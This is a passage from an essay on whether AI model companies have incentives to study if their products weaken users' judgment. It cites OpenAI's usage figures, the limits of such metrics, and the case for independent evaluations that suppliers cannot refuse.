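Schools and employers are more promising customers, because they pay for the assistant and are also worse off if their students or staff can't manage without it. Google cut back its search adverts after long experiments, but found that this was good for its business in the end. Nobody has shown that companies also benefit when their assistants leave users needing them less.

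Executives may also prefer not to know whether an assistant weakens its users' judgment, because the findings could be used against the company. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, and politicians and lawyers have used it against the company ever since. Companies can more comfortably publish figures on use. In May 2026 OpenAI listed "concrete signals of positive impact" from its partner countries, including 1.5 million prompts from teachers in Kazakhstan and a survey in which nine in ten found ChatGPT useful. PyTorchKR reports that by November the company was warning governments that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning.

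The same report recommends independent evaluation that a supplier can't refuse. Governments need this because suppliers can be involved in testing their own products, as OpenAI is in Estonia, where it is a partner in the trial. A few organisations have started on the work. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) announces a series of independent evaluations of classroom tools, with a summary of every study to be published whether or not the results are encouraging. Much work remains, since Stanford researchers reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, none of them from American schools.

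Outside researchers have some advantages over the companies. They can assign volunteers to assistants from rival firms, use tests that no developer has seen, and publish results that make every company look bad. Users can also export their own chats and donate them, so researchers can get records without the company's help.

Independent researchers can't hold a commercial model fixed for six months or change one of its behaviors while leaving the rest alone. They also can't test a model before its release unless the company gives them access. Their trials would therefore tend to come late and to show that one product was worse for its users without showing why. A ministry buying assistants for every school could ask for a contract that guarantees a stable version, access to a second variant and the right to publish. Individual subscribers, who are the ones asking about their jobs and marriages,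 don't have that bargaining power.
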